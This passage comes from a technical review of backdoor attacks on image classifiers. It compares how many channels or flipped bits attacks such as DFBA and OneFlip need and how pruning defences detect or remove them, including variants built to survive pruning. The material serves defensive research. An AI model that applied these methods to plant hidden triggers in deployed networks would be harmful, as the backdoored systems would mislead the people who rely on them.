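The attacks typically replaced one to three filters in the first layer, along with some filters in later convolutional layers. They used between 3% and 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer. Their attack success rate (ASR) was at least 96% on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about three points. On house numbers, a small convolutional network had an ASR of 99% to 100%, and its clean accuracy fell from 89% to between 86% and 88%, depending on the trigger.

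Hong and colleagues used a fixed trigger pattern, such as a small checkerboard, for the fully connected networks and the house-number network. For all the CIFAR-10 and face networks, they also adjusted the trigger so that it already produced a large response at some layer before they edited the rest of the network. In those networks, layers that the attacker never edited help recognise the trigger.

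### Why one channel per layer can be enough

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced DFBA, the attack that edits a single channel per layer. It needs no images or training.

One channel per layer is enough because the channels only have to signal whether the trigger is present. A first-layer channel can detect the trigger if it outputs zero on clean images and a positive number on triggered ones. One channel in each later layer amplifies this signal and passes it on, and the final weights add it to the target class's score and subtract it from the others. Suppose the detector outputs 0.1 when it sees the trigger, and three later channels each multiply their input by 10. The last channel then outputs 100, far more than the usual difference between two class scores. On a clean image the detector outputs zero, so the last channel does too.

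The detector must be very selective for this to work, and even a small patch makes that possible. Cao and colleagues consider a 4 × 4 pixel patch and an image with random pixel values. With one choice of settings, such an image has at most about a 3 in a billion chance of activating the detector, because all 16 pixels must be close to the trigger's values. Real images aren't random, so the measured rate is more informative. In ten networks trained on five datasets, the path was active on one of 185,260 clean test images and on every triggered image.

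A channel also covers the whole image, so a single first-layer channel can detect the patch anywhere in it. On handwritten digits, the ASR stayed at 100% when the trigger was moved. If "neuron" meant one position in a feature map, as in *BadNets*, that channel would count as hundreds of neurons.

The ASR was 100% in all ten networks. Clean accuracy fell from 92.16% to 91.33% in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, by less than 0.1 points in two traffic-sign networks, and by 2.62 and 2.68 points in two deeper ResNets trained on ImageNet. Since the path is inactive on clean images, the network classifies them exactly as if those channels had been deleted, so accuracy falls because the channels no longer do what they did before. Cao and colleagues pick the channels largely at random, and suspect that they are more likely to overwrite important ones on a harder dataset. The ImageNet networks also have more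 layers, so the attack overwrites more channels.

Excluding shortcut convolutions, a CIFAR ResNet-18 has 17 convolutions with 3,904 channels in total. One channel from each makes 17 channels, or 0.4% of the total. The filters for these 17 channels contain about 30,600 weights, or 0.3% of the network's parameters.

On handwritten digits, DFBA's success depends on the edited path and not just on the trigger's pattern, although the attacker does fit that pattern to the detector channel. The best 2 × 2 pixel patch that Cao and colleagues could find for an ordinary network had a success rate of 9.84%, about what guessing would give with ten classes. DFBA reached 100% with a patch of the same size.

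### Adding a neuron instead of editing one

The LoneNeuron attack (2022) adds a single neuron to the network, so the attacker must be able to change the architecture. The attack is close to the ideal that Gu and colleagues described for an attacker, a separate detector that overrules the original network.

A single unit designed by an attacker can be more complex than a single channel in a ResNet-18. The channel can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, rescale it and apply a ReLU, which limits how complicated a one-channel detector can be. An attacker who designs a new unit can make it compute anything, and even a large program would count as one neuron. The attack therefore shows how little an attacker has to add, but not how few of a network's own channels can carry a backdoor.

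### One flipped bit

The smallest counts come from attacks on a network already in use. These attacks can use Rowhammer, a hardware technique that can flip stored bits by very rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Flipping many chosen bits at once is hard, so researchers have tried to plant backdoors with as few flips as possible.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Targeted Bit Trojan (2020) needs on the order of 100 bit flips and ProFlip (2021) on the order of 10. Both attack quantized networks, which store each weight as a small integer, often 8 bits long. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) notes that earlier attacks of this kind mainly alter the final scoring layer.

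The number of bit flips a trojan needs depends heavily on how the network stores its weights. When Li and colleagues adapted the Targeted Bit Trojan to ordinary 32-bit weights, it needed about 2,050 flips on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while their own attack, OneFlip, needs one. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduces a one-bit attack for quantized networks too.

OneFlip's attack success rate was 99.96% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 99.35% on a traffic-sign VGG-16 and 99.93% on a CIFAR-100 PreAct-ResNet-18. It was 99.33% on an ImageNet vision transformer, which isn't a convolutional network, and averaged 99.6% across all four networks. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Li and colleagues kept only combinations of bit and trigger that worked on all of the attacker's sample images, so these figures don't represent typical bits.

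Suitable weights aren't rare, however. In the final layer of the CIFAR-10 network, flipping one stored bit could produce a large enough increase in 789 of the 5,120 weights, including at least 69 for each class. Some of these are later ruled out because the flip lowers accuracy too much or because no trigger works well enough.

### Why one bit is not a one-unit backdoor

OneFlip changes one connection between a channel and a class score. The attacker then computes a trigger that drives this channel to a very high value through the network's existing layers.

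Suppose the channel contributes to the target class's score with a weight of 0.75 and to a rival class's score with a weight of 0.9. On a clean image it outputs 0.1, so it barely affects either score. The trigger raises the output to 10, which adds 7.5 points to the target and 9 to the rival, and the rival scores higher. If a flipped bit changes the 0.75 to 1.5, the trigger adds 15 points to the target, and the target scores higher. On the clean image the flip adds only 0.075 points, which will rarely change the label.

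In this example neither the trigger nor the flip works alone, and Li and colleagues found the same in real networks:

| Network | ASR, trigger only | ASR, flipped bit only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% |

The single flipped bit activates the backdoor only if all the earlier layers first turn the trigger into a high value in one particular channel. They do this with weights already learned from clean images. Nobody has counted how many channels take part.

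Further training on clean images gives some support to this account. Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs (passes through the training data), then applied triggers made for the original version. The average output of the chosen channels changed by no more than 0.003. The channels seem to respond to the trigger because of features that the ordinary task maintains. The change was much larger in the ImageNet transformer, at 0.6 to 0.9, but some one-bit attacks using these triggers still succeeded almost every time.

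An attack can succeed on some images without any edits to the network. Li and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, which are faint patterns computed to push every image towards one class of an unaltered network. These succeeded on 44% of images in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Counting altered units would give this attack a carrier of size zero, so the number of edits does not measure how much of the network an attack uses.

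In a preliminary experiment for OneFlip on the same kind of network, Li and colleagues raised one final-layer weight at a time and set the activation of the channel feeding it to 2 on ordinary test images, without any trigger. For many weights, this sent a large share of the images to the target class, and raising the weight reduced clean accuracy only slightly. This stimulation test suggests that one channel in the last layer can be a sufficient set if its weight to the target class is large enough. But some weights in the experiment were as high as 40, whereas a single usable bit flip typically gives a weight between 1 and 2, so the real attack has to activate its channel more strongly.

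### The counts side by side

These trojans differ in what the attacker edits and in how freely they choose the trigger:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Network and data | Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | Usually 1–3 first-layer filters, plus some later filters and neurons | Small convolutional network, house numbers | Fixed | 99–100% | 1–3 |
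| DFBA | 1 channel per layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fitted to the first channel | 100% | 0.83 |
| DFBA | 1 channel per layer | ResNet-101, ImageNet | Fitted to the first channel | 100% | 2.68 |
| Targeted Bit Trojan, adapted to 32-bit weights | About 2,050 bits | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Chosen before the bits | 96.86% | 1.26 |
| OneFlip | 1 bit | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fitted to one late channel | 99.96% | 0.01 |

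OneFlip changes one bit, whereas the filters on DFBA's path in a ResNet-18 take up about a million. But DFBA is better evidence of how few channels can carry a backdoor, because its 17 channels include the trigger's detector and OneFlip's bit doesn't.

### What concentration costs the attacker

A backdoor that runs through one channel per layer is easy to see if one has the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues found a very high trigger-activated change (TAC) for DFBA on all four of their datasets, not just CIFAR-10. These are the highest values in the last convolutional layer of each ResNet-18, with the patch attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3% for comparison:

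| Dataset | DFBA | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 413 | 3.90 | 8.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 413 | 7.32 | 9.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 959 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
| Imagenette | 959 | 15.3 | 18.4 |

Some of this difference is unavoidable. If the target class needs 10 more points, 50 channels can supply 0.2 each, but a single channel has to supply all 10. Most of the difference is probably a design choice, though. DFBA's TAC is the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that it reflects the amplification built into the path more than the images. In a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, DFBA reached an ASR of 100% with a TAC of only 5.67. So a one-channel backdoor can work without a very large TAC, and a modest TAC doesn't prove that a backdoor is spread across many channels.

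DFBA's path also stands out without the trigger. The highest channel Lipschitz bound was 17.8 in the backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 6.09 in a clean network. In the VGG-16, the highest bound was 20.7, compared with 7.75 in a clean network, and it revealed the attack more clearly than TAC did.

One would expect pruning to work well against such a path. In a plain chain, deleting any one channel stops the attack, though a ResNet's shortcuts may make more deletions necessary. Xu and Koffas ran four pruning methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with DFBA:

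| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.99% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.03% | 86.85% |
| RNP | 0.90% | 88.96% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | 9.55% | 88.96% |
| Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) | 9.57% | 88.96% |

The last three methods stopped most or all of the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points, as expected if they removed channels that do nothing on clean images.

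Cao and colleagues accept that pruning can stop the basic version of DFBA, but they built other versions meant to survive it. In one, clean images also activate the backdoor path, though much less than triggered images do, so the path no longer looks dormant. This version kept a high ASR on handwritten digits after fine-pruning. Another makes the channels in the middle layers less sensitive, and it kept a high ASR on the same task after CLP. Cao and colleagues also report 100% ASR on CIFAR-10 after both defences. The disagreement with Xu and Koffas probably comes from testing different versions. A one-channel backdoor is fragile if the defender can find the channel, but its small size doesn't guarantee that they will.

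The two groups also disagree about fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on images that don't activate the path doesn't change it, for the same reason it should leave any silent channel unchanged. They measured an ASR of 100% after fine-tuning a small CIFAR-10 network. Xu and Koffas found that plain fine-tuning cut the ASR to 10.10% in a ResNet-18. The proof covers only gradient updates, but weight decay also shrinks weights that have no gradient, and fine-tuning can update the batch-normalisation statistics. A long chain would be especially vulnerable to these changes. If each of 17 steps lost 10% of its strength, only about a sixth of the signal would get through.

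Hand-set backdoors that use more units and avoid the least active filters held up reasonably well against fine-pruning. Hong and colleagues pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by 5% and still measured ASRs between 81% and 96%. After pruning, backdoors from ordinary poisoning had lower ASRs on house numbers (69% and 80%) than the hand-set ones (96% and 89%), but higher ASRs on CIFAR-10 (93% to 98%, against 81% to 90%). Cao and colleagues suggest spreading DFBA over several paths to make it more robust. An attacker who expects a defence therefore has a reason to use more channels than the minimum.

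### Why training need not find the minimum

DFBA shows that a ResNet-18 can hold a working backdoor in one channel per layer. Capacity alone therefore does not force a trained backdoor to occupy dozens of channels.

But ordinary training doesn't reward a small backdoor. It adjusts every weight whose change lowers the error on the poisoned images, so if forty channels can each help a little to detect the patch, all forty are likely to change. Weight decay may even favour spreading the backdoor across channels, because it penalises the square of each weight. Ten equally active channels with weights of 1 raise a score as much as one such channel with a weight of 10, but their squared weights add up to 10 rather than 100.

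The engineered attacks DFBA and OneFlip also have an advantage that poisoning usually lacks, because they fit the trigger to a channel. An ordinary poisoning attack fixes the trigger first, and the network must learn to detect it. A single first-layer filter may be able to detect a patch of solid colour, but no single filter in that layer may be able to detect a slight warp of the whole image. One channel per layer is therefore a minimum for triggers that the attacker is free to choose. Finding out how close a trained backdoor comes to that minimum requires measurements on trained networks.

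## Does the number depend on the trigger and the architecture?

Most of the channel counts so far come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They depend so much on how each method ranks channels and when it stops that we can't use them to conclude that some triggers occupy more channels than others.

The rest of the evidence is indirect, showing only which triggers survive pruning and how strongly channels respond to them. None of the experiments below measured the smallest disabling or sufficient set for different triggers or architectures, so any conclusion about the number of units is an inference.

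### Which triggers survive pruning

Xu, Koffas and colleagues put eleven backdoors into CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks by training, with a default poisoning rate of 5%, and pruned each network with four methods. These are the attack success rates (ASR), in per cent:

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Warp | 99.37 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
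| IAD | Varies with the image | 97.10 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| SSDT | Varies with the image, works only on chosen classes | 90.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| Bpp | Coarser colours | 99.93 | 18.89 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 5.79 |
| DFST | Image style | 100 | 93.84 | 3.72 | 3.53 | 12.68 |
| BadNets | 3 × 3 patch | 100 | 71.71 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 |
| LC | Clean-label patch | 100 | 93.57 | 24.43 | 0.38 | 33.60 |
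| Blend | Faint noise over the whole image | 100 | 99.99 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 |
| AdvDoor | Faint pattern computed to resemble the target class | 100 | 98.69 | 28.83 | 6.13 | 44.60 |
| Adap-blend | Faint Hello Kitty image, built to evade defences | 99.67 | 95.50 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 |
| Narcissus | Clean-label, pattern computed to resemble the target class | 99.64 | 96.54 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 |

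The attack success rates of WaNet, IAD and SSDT fell below 5% under every method. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) rank channels in quite different ways, so it is evidently easy to find a set of channels whose removal disables these backdoors. Fine-pruning adds little evidence for this because it also retrains the network, and retraining alone cut the three success rates to 0.99%, 2.16% and 0.70%.

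For Blend, removing the backdoor depended almost entirely on the method. ANP and CLP nearly eliminated the attack, while fine-pruning had no effect. There may well be a small set of channels whose removal disables the backdoor. If so, fine-pruning missed it either because those channels aren't among the least active in the last layer or because pruning stopped too soon.

The same reasoning applies to ten of the eleven networks in the table, all except Narcissus, because at least one method brought their ASR below 7%. Adap-blend barely qualifies, because RNP also lowered clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63% when it stopped the attack.

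Xu, Koffas and colleagues suggest that triggers which barely alter the picture need more influential features inside the network, and so stand out more. WaNet, IAD and Bpp fit that idea. But WaNet also trains the network to tell the right warp from similar decoy warps, which may itself favour a few specialised channels.

The broader evidence for the suggestion is weak. Among the 61 backdoored networks in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time, Tajalli and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between how much a trigger alters the image and how much of a trace the backdoor leaves in the channels. The 95% interval is −0.51 to 0.05, so there may be no relationship.

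### Triggers made of target-class features

Narcissus is the hardest case for pruning, and it might need no channels of its own. Its trigger is a pattern computed on a stand-in network to look like the target class. A network trained on clean images already has channels that respond to such features and raise the target's score, so poisoning may only have to strengthen that response. In one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a universal pattern of this general kind sent 44% of images to the target class with no edits to the network.

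If 40 channels detect features of birds, each with a weight of 1 for the bird score, and the trigger raises each channel by 0.3, the bird score rises by 12, although no single channel changes much. Deleting the 40 channels would stop the attack, but the network could no longer recognise birds.

Nobody has measured whether Narcissus works this way, and the AdvDoor results in the same study count against the simplest version of the explanation. AdvDoor's pattern also resembles its target class, but CLP reduced that attack's success rate to 6.13%, so a backdoor with this kind of trigger can still depend on a few outlying channels. One difference is that Narcissus could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, while AdvDoor was limited to 8. A stronger pattern gets more of its effect from ordinary channels and depends less on specially trained ones.

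Xu, Koffas and colleagues also stopped ten earlier attacks, with little loss of accuracy, by using the real trigger to choose which last-layer channels to prune. Narcissus was probably among the ten. If so, it has channels that a defender could remove, and the four methods in the table failed to find them.

Clean-label poisoning by itself doesn't protect a backdoor from pruning. LC is also a clean-label attack, and CLP cut it to 0.38%.

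### The same patch attack with two different results

Zheng and colleagues, who developed CLP, reported that it reduced the success rate of a patch attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 100% to 1.38%. Xu, Koffas and colleagues got 49.02% using the original code with its default settings. Both groups used a 3 × 3 patch.

Their training differed in several ways:

| Setting | Zheng and colleagues | Xu, Koffas and colleagues |
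|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 5% |
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| How the rate falls | Gradually (cosine schedule) | In steps, after 100 and 150 epochs |
| Epochs | 150 | 200 |
| Clean accuracy, before → after CLP | 93.86% → 93.46% | 93.13% → 88.99% |

The poisoning rate can't explain much of the gap, because Zheng and colleagues also tried 5%, and the ASR after CLP was still only 6.42%. CLP also probably didn't prune too cautiously in the second study, since clean accuracy fell by more than four points. It removed many channels that the ordinary task used, but missed enough backdoor channels for the attack to work half the time.

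The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Weight decay shrinks weights in proportion to the learning rate, so if both groups used similar decay, filters that do little would have stayed larger in the network trained at the lower rate. More of that network's outliers might then have been unrelated to the backdoor. This is a guess, and chance differences between training runs could also be responsible.

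RNP also did worse on this network, leaving an ASR of 13.82% and clean accuracy of 84.04%, compared with 0.20% and 92.22% in its developers' experiments. Because the two methods have little in common, this suggests that the channels in this network were harder to separate. If ordinary training choices can move the result for one trigger from 1% to 49%, a difference of that size between two triggers, each tested on a single network, isn't good evidence that the triggers differ.

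### How strongly channels respond to each trigger

Tajalli and colleagues measured trigger-activated change (TAC) for each attack, along with the TAC-UCLC product (TUP), which corrects for how much the same trigger would affect a clean network. TAC here is the highest value in the last convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and TUP is the average over that layer:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | TAC | TUP |
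|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 8.03 | 23.1 |
| Blend | 5% | 99.8% | 3.05 | 3.68 |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 4.30 | 3.94 |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.5% | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| WaNet | 2% | 95.3% | 14.3 | 8.56 |
| Bpp | 5% | 99.8% | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| Bpp | 2% | 69.5% | 7.48 | 10.9 |
| DFST | 5% | 100% | 6.41 | 3.70 |
| DFST | 0.3% | 100% | 11.8 | 4.47 |
| Adap-patch | 5% | 30.1% | 6.44 | 8.38 |
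| Adap-patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.94 | 10.2 |
| Adap-blend | 5% | 53.9% | 2.14 | 3.34 |
| Adap-blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Narcissus | 5% | 100% | 6.23 | 2.15 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Grond | 5% | 92.9% | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| Grond | 0.3% | 76.6% | 2.30 | 1.78 |

Grond is near the bottom because an attacker who controls training can also make it spread a backdoor so that no channel stands out.

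The type of trigger seems to affect TUP consistently. Tajalli and colleagues got the same TUP ranking of BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Bpp across random seeds and when they changed the target class. Bpp and the patch produce a strong response that clean networks lack, and Blend produces a much weaker one.

These values also agree fairly well with the pruning results. Nine attacks appear in both studies, including Grond and DFBA, which edits one channel per layer. Across the nine, average ASR after the four pruning methods has a rank correlation of −0.80 with TUP at the 5% poisoning rate and −0.85 with TAC. So attacks that cause larger changes in the last layer tend to be easier to prune away. The two studies trained separate networks, and nine attacks is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if pruning works best on backdoors with a few strongly responding channels.

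It still isn't a count, since these TUP values are averages over the whole layer.

### Weak attacks can look diffuse

A low TAC may only mean that the attack failed, not that the backdoor is spread thinly over many channels. With Bpp on Imagenette, lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% reduced TAC from 59.2 to 0.394, the lowest value Tajalli and colleagues recorded for any network. The ASR in that network was 1.02%, so it had hardly any backdoor.

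With the trigger and poisoning rate held fixed, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 still ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across random seeds. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with a weaker backdoor, and 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. Comparing a weak WaNet run with a strong patch run would therefore make the difference between the triggers look larger than it is.

The main ranking doesn't change when networks with failed attacks are excluded. Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 networks with an attack success rate below 60%, and Grond still had the smallest overall trace in the channels. A stricter cut-off of 80% removes 25 of the 76 networks and leaves only one of Grond's. They retrained that configuration 14 more times, and its TUP stayed between 1.68 and 1.87, lower than the TUP of any of the 28 comparison networks.

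### Fewer poisoned images, but often a larger response

A backdoor learned from fewer poisoned examples is evidently not always fainter. For the patch, reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% raised TAC on all four datasets and doubled it on CIFAR-10, far more than the 17% by which TAC typically varies between seeds. For DFST and Blend, TAC rose on three of the four datasets. Each figure comes from one network, and the reason for the increases isn't clear.

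Pruning results show no consistent trend with the poisoning rate either. Zheng and colleagues tested CLP at three rates, but their table seems to have the 1% and 10% rows swapped, judging by their main results and their own description. With the rows corrected, the patch attack's ASR after pruning was 1.38%, 6.42% and 2.76% at poisoning rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, and the blended attack's was 1.90%, 2.34% and 0.83%. Only the clean-label attack got steadily harder to remove as the rate fell, with ASRs of 2.84%, 5.96% and 10.04%.

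### A small patch is local in the image, not in the channels

A patch covers a few pixels, whereas a blend or a warp covers the whole picture. It is tempting to conclude that a patch backdoor must also occupy fewer channels. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, measured how concentrated each trigger's effect is across image positions in CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks. The patch was 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner, and SIG is the wave pattern. On this scale, 1 means that the effect is confined to very few positions, and 0 means that it is spread over all of them:

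| Trigger | Concentration in an early layer | Relative size of the change, early | Relative size of the change, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.939 | 0.204 | 1.379 |
| WaNet | 0.007 | 0.833 | 1.091 |
| Blend | 0.000 | 0.796 | 1.629 |
| SIG | 0.00002 | 0.333 | 1.813 |

The contrast in the early layer follows almost entirely from the sizes of the patch and filters. A 3 × 3 filter can spread a change by only one position in each direction, so after the first five convolutions a 5 × 5 patch in the corner can affect at most a 10 × 10 square, or 100 of 1,024 positions. An untrained network would show the same contrast. By the end of the third stage the change can reach every position, and in the last stage the patch's concentration is much lower (Yu reports it as both 0.33 and 0.001).

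The area a trigger covers doesn't determine how many channels respond to it. Every filter in the first layer slides over the corner with the patch, so all 64 channels could respond to it. A blended trigger could change all 1,024 positions in only three channels.

### Triggers also differ in how far they overshoot

Yu also tested whether each trigger's effect on the last layer could be removed as a single direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the 512 channel averages. The test had access to images with and without the real trigger. It finds the direction $u$ in which the trigger mainly moves the averages $h$, and subtracts that part:

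$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

This reduced the attack success rate to 13.9% for the patch, but only to 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blend and 94.1% for SIG. In all four cases, $u$ was almost parallel to the target class's weights in the scoring layer (cosine 0.93 to 0.97), so the method had not picked the wrong direction for the last three.

What differed was how far the triggered images were past the decision boundary. Write $m$ for the target's lead over the next best class, $\delta_t$ for the points the target loses when $u$ is removed, and $\delta_o$ for the points the best rival gains. The label changes only if

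$$m - (\delta_t + \delta_o) < 0$$

If the target leads by 6 points, and removing $u$ lowers its score by 4 and raises the best rival's by 1, the target still leads by 1. This remaining lead averaged −0.67 for the patch, 0.11 for WaNet, 0.44 for Blend and 0.75 for SIG. The share of labels that changed fell in the same order, from 86% to 6%. Across twelve networks, the correlation between the remaining lead and this share was −0.98. A strong correlation is expected, because the remaining lead is nearly another measure of whether the label changes.

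The size of the disabling set, the channels a defender has to remove, depends partly on the target's lead. Suppose two triggers each switch on the same 20 channels, and each channel adds one point to that lead. If the target is ahead by 4.5 points with one trigger and 14.5 with the other, the defender has to remove five channels in the first case and fifteen in the second. A larger disabling set for one trigger may therefore reflect a more confident backdoor rather than a more widely spread one.

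### One target class or many

All-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves each label up one place, ought to need more from the last layer than all-to-one attacks do. A channel that only signals the trigger's presence can't produce them by itself. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount $b_c$ to the score of class $c$, whatever the picture. An image of class $c$ gets the next label up only if

$$b_{c+1} - b_c > z_c - z_{c+1} > 0$$

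where $z_c$ is its score for class $c$ without the trigger. The right-hand inequality holds because the network labels the clean image correctly. Every class therefore needs a larger $b$ than the one before it, and since the last class shifts to the first, this is impossible. The trigger's effect on the last layer has to depend on the true class.

A disabling set need not be larger, though. If a few early channels detect the trigger for all ten shifts, deleting those channels stops all ten. Zheng and colleagues' CLP results fit this. In CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks with patch backdoors, CLP reduced the all-to-all ASR from 93.89% to 1.06% and the all-to-one ASR to 1.38%.

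Retraining was much less effective against the all-to-all version. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 60.76%, compared with 2.16% for all-to-one, and fine-pruning left 66.82%, compared with 2.97%. One explanation is that an all-to-all backdoor uses the network's ordinary recognition of the object, which fine-tuning on clean images preserves. In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues tested a defence that looks for training images the network learns unusually quickly. The defence left an ASR of 93.93% against a traffic-sign ResNet-18 whose backdoor gave different classes different targets. They similarly argue that such a backdoor has to build on the ordinary task, so the network learns it more slowly.

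### Do ReLU units favour backdoors?

Wang and colleagues also propose a reason why common architectures learn backdoors so readily. A patch trigger turns an image $x$ into

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot t$$

where $t$ holds the patch's colours and $m$ is 1 on the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. Every triggered image therefore has the same values at those pixels. If images had only three pixels and the trigger set the third to 1, all triggered images would lie on a flat plane, (anything, anything, 1). A backdoor that always works gives this whole flat region one label.

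Networks built from ReLUs easily produce flat regions. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. If the trigger pushes a unit's input above zero on every triggered image, the unit computes a weighted sum on those images. If every unit in a layer does this, the layer is linear on those images and can easily treat a flat region as a single block.

Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a method that confines the backdoor to chosen neurons, and plotted those neurons' values before the ReLU. Triggered images pushed the values above zero. The researchers saw no such shift on clean images, or in a network without a backdoor, with or without the trigger.

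This supports the idea that backdoor units switch on together when the trigger appears. It can't show how many units an ordinary backdoor uses, because the researchers chose in advance which neurons would carry it. The geometric argument also applies only to patches. If a blended trigger makes up 20% of every pixel, then $\tilde{x} = 0.8x + 0.2t$, and two pictures still differ wherever they differed before. Images with a blended trigger therefore share no flat region, and neither do warped images. The effect also doesn't seem to require ReLUs, since Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in layers without piecewise-linear functions.

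### Backdoors in VGG networks and ResNets

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on patch backdoors in ResNets, VGG networks and SENets of different depths. SENets add a step that rescales each channel according to the image. CLP's cut-off $u$, measured in standard deviations above a layer's average, generally worked between 3 and 4, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other architectures. CLP also worked over a wider range of cut-offs on VGG networks and SENets than on ResNets.

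The backdoor channels in that VGG-16 must have been extreme outliers, and few channels can exceed a cut-off of 9. By Cantelli's inequality, at most one value in 82 can be nine standard deviations above the average. That limits the rule to pruning 6 channels in a layer of 512, 3 in a layer of 256, 1 in a layer of 128 and none in a layer of 64. In total, it can prune at most 47 of the 4,224 convolutional channels in a standard VGG-16. If pruning at this cut-off stopped the attack, as "best" implies, the backdoor had a disabling set of no more than 1.1% of the channels.

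Deleting 30 channels, or 0.6%, was enough to remove a patch backdoor from ResNet-18. Both figures are upper limits, so we can't use them to determine which architecture's backdoor is smaller, but they suggest that deleting about 1% of the channels can remove a patch backdoor from either architecture. The more distinct outliers in VGG-16 may also help explain why methods for locating planted backdoors scored about twice as well on VGG networks as on ResNets.

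The width of a layer affects this kind of pruning even if the backdoor stays the same. In a layer of 16 channels, no channel can be more than 3.9 standard deviations above the layer's average, so CLP with $u = 4$ would never prune anything there. If pruning fails in a narrow network, the reason could be this rule rather than a backdoor that uses more channels.

Tajalli and colleagues measured TAC in VGG-16 for only three attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.39 for Narcissus and 0.608 for Grond, compared with 6.23 and 2.43 in ResNet-18. Part of that gap comes from the size of the feature maps. TAC is the square root of the squared changes summed over all positions in a map, and the last maps in a standard VGG-16 are 2 × 2 on images of this size, while ResNet-18's are 4 × 4. The same change at every position would therefore give VGG-16 half the TAC. For the same reason, TAC tends to be higher on datasets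 with larger images. The order of the attacks is easier to compare, and it was the same in both architectures on all three datasets tested, with DFBA highest and Grond lowest.

Some triggers don't work equally well in every architecture. Bpp had an attack success rate of 99.8% in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 but 59.52% in VGG-16, so comparing how the two networks encode this backdoor would mostly compare a strong attack with a weak one.

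*InstantForget* reports a test for triggered images that fails on VGG16-BN (VGG-16 with batch normalisation), which seems at first to contradict CLP's success on VGG-16. Yu flags an image as triggered if its last-layer values are unusually far from the clean average, allowing for how the values normally vary together. The threshold falsely flags about 10% of clean images. On ResNet-18, the test caught 92.6% of triggered images, averaged over four triggers, and the defence built on it worked on six of eight architectures. The test caught only 27.2% on EfficientNet-B0, and on VGG16-BN it caught 10.1%, which is no better than chance. It failed on these two for every trigger.

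The two findings are compatible because CLP looks for unusual weights in any layer, whereas this test looks for unusual values in the last hidden layer. A few extreme channels in the middle of a VGG network could make an image with the trigger look like an ordinary member of the target class by that layer. The test may also have failed because Yu estimated normal variation from 2,000 clean images, which would be too few for the 4,096 values in the last hidden layer of the standard VGG16-BN. In either case, the failure isn't evidence that the backdoor occupies many channels.

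### Is it the dataset or the architecture?

Xu, Koffas and colleagues also ran CLP on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, which has 43 classes, and on ImageNet200, a set of 200 classes from ImageNet. These are the ASRs after pruning, in per cent. Before pruning they were all between 77% and 100%:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
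| BadNets | 49.02 | 0.47 | 64.86 |
| Blend | 0.54 | 0.00 | 23.38 |
| Bpp | 1.89 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| WaNet | 2.12 | 18.14 | 99.78 |
| IAD | 0.74 | 14.63 | 84.49 |
| SSDT | 1.20 | 19.31 | 94.00 |
| AdvDoor | 6.13 | 66.39 | 100 |
| Narcissus | 97.82 | 97.60 | 86.37 |

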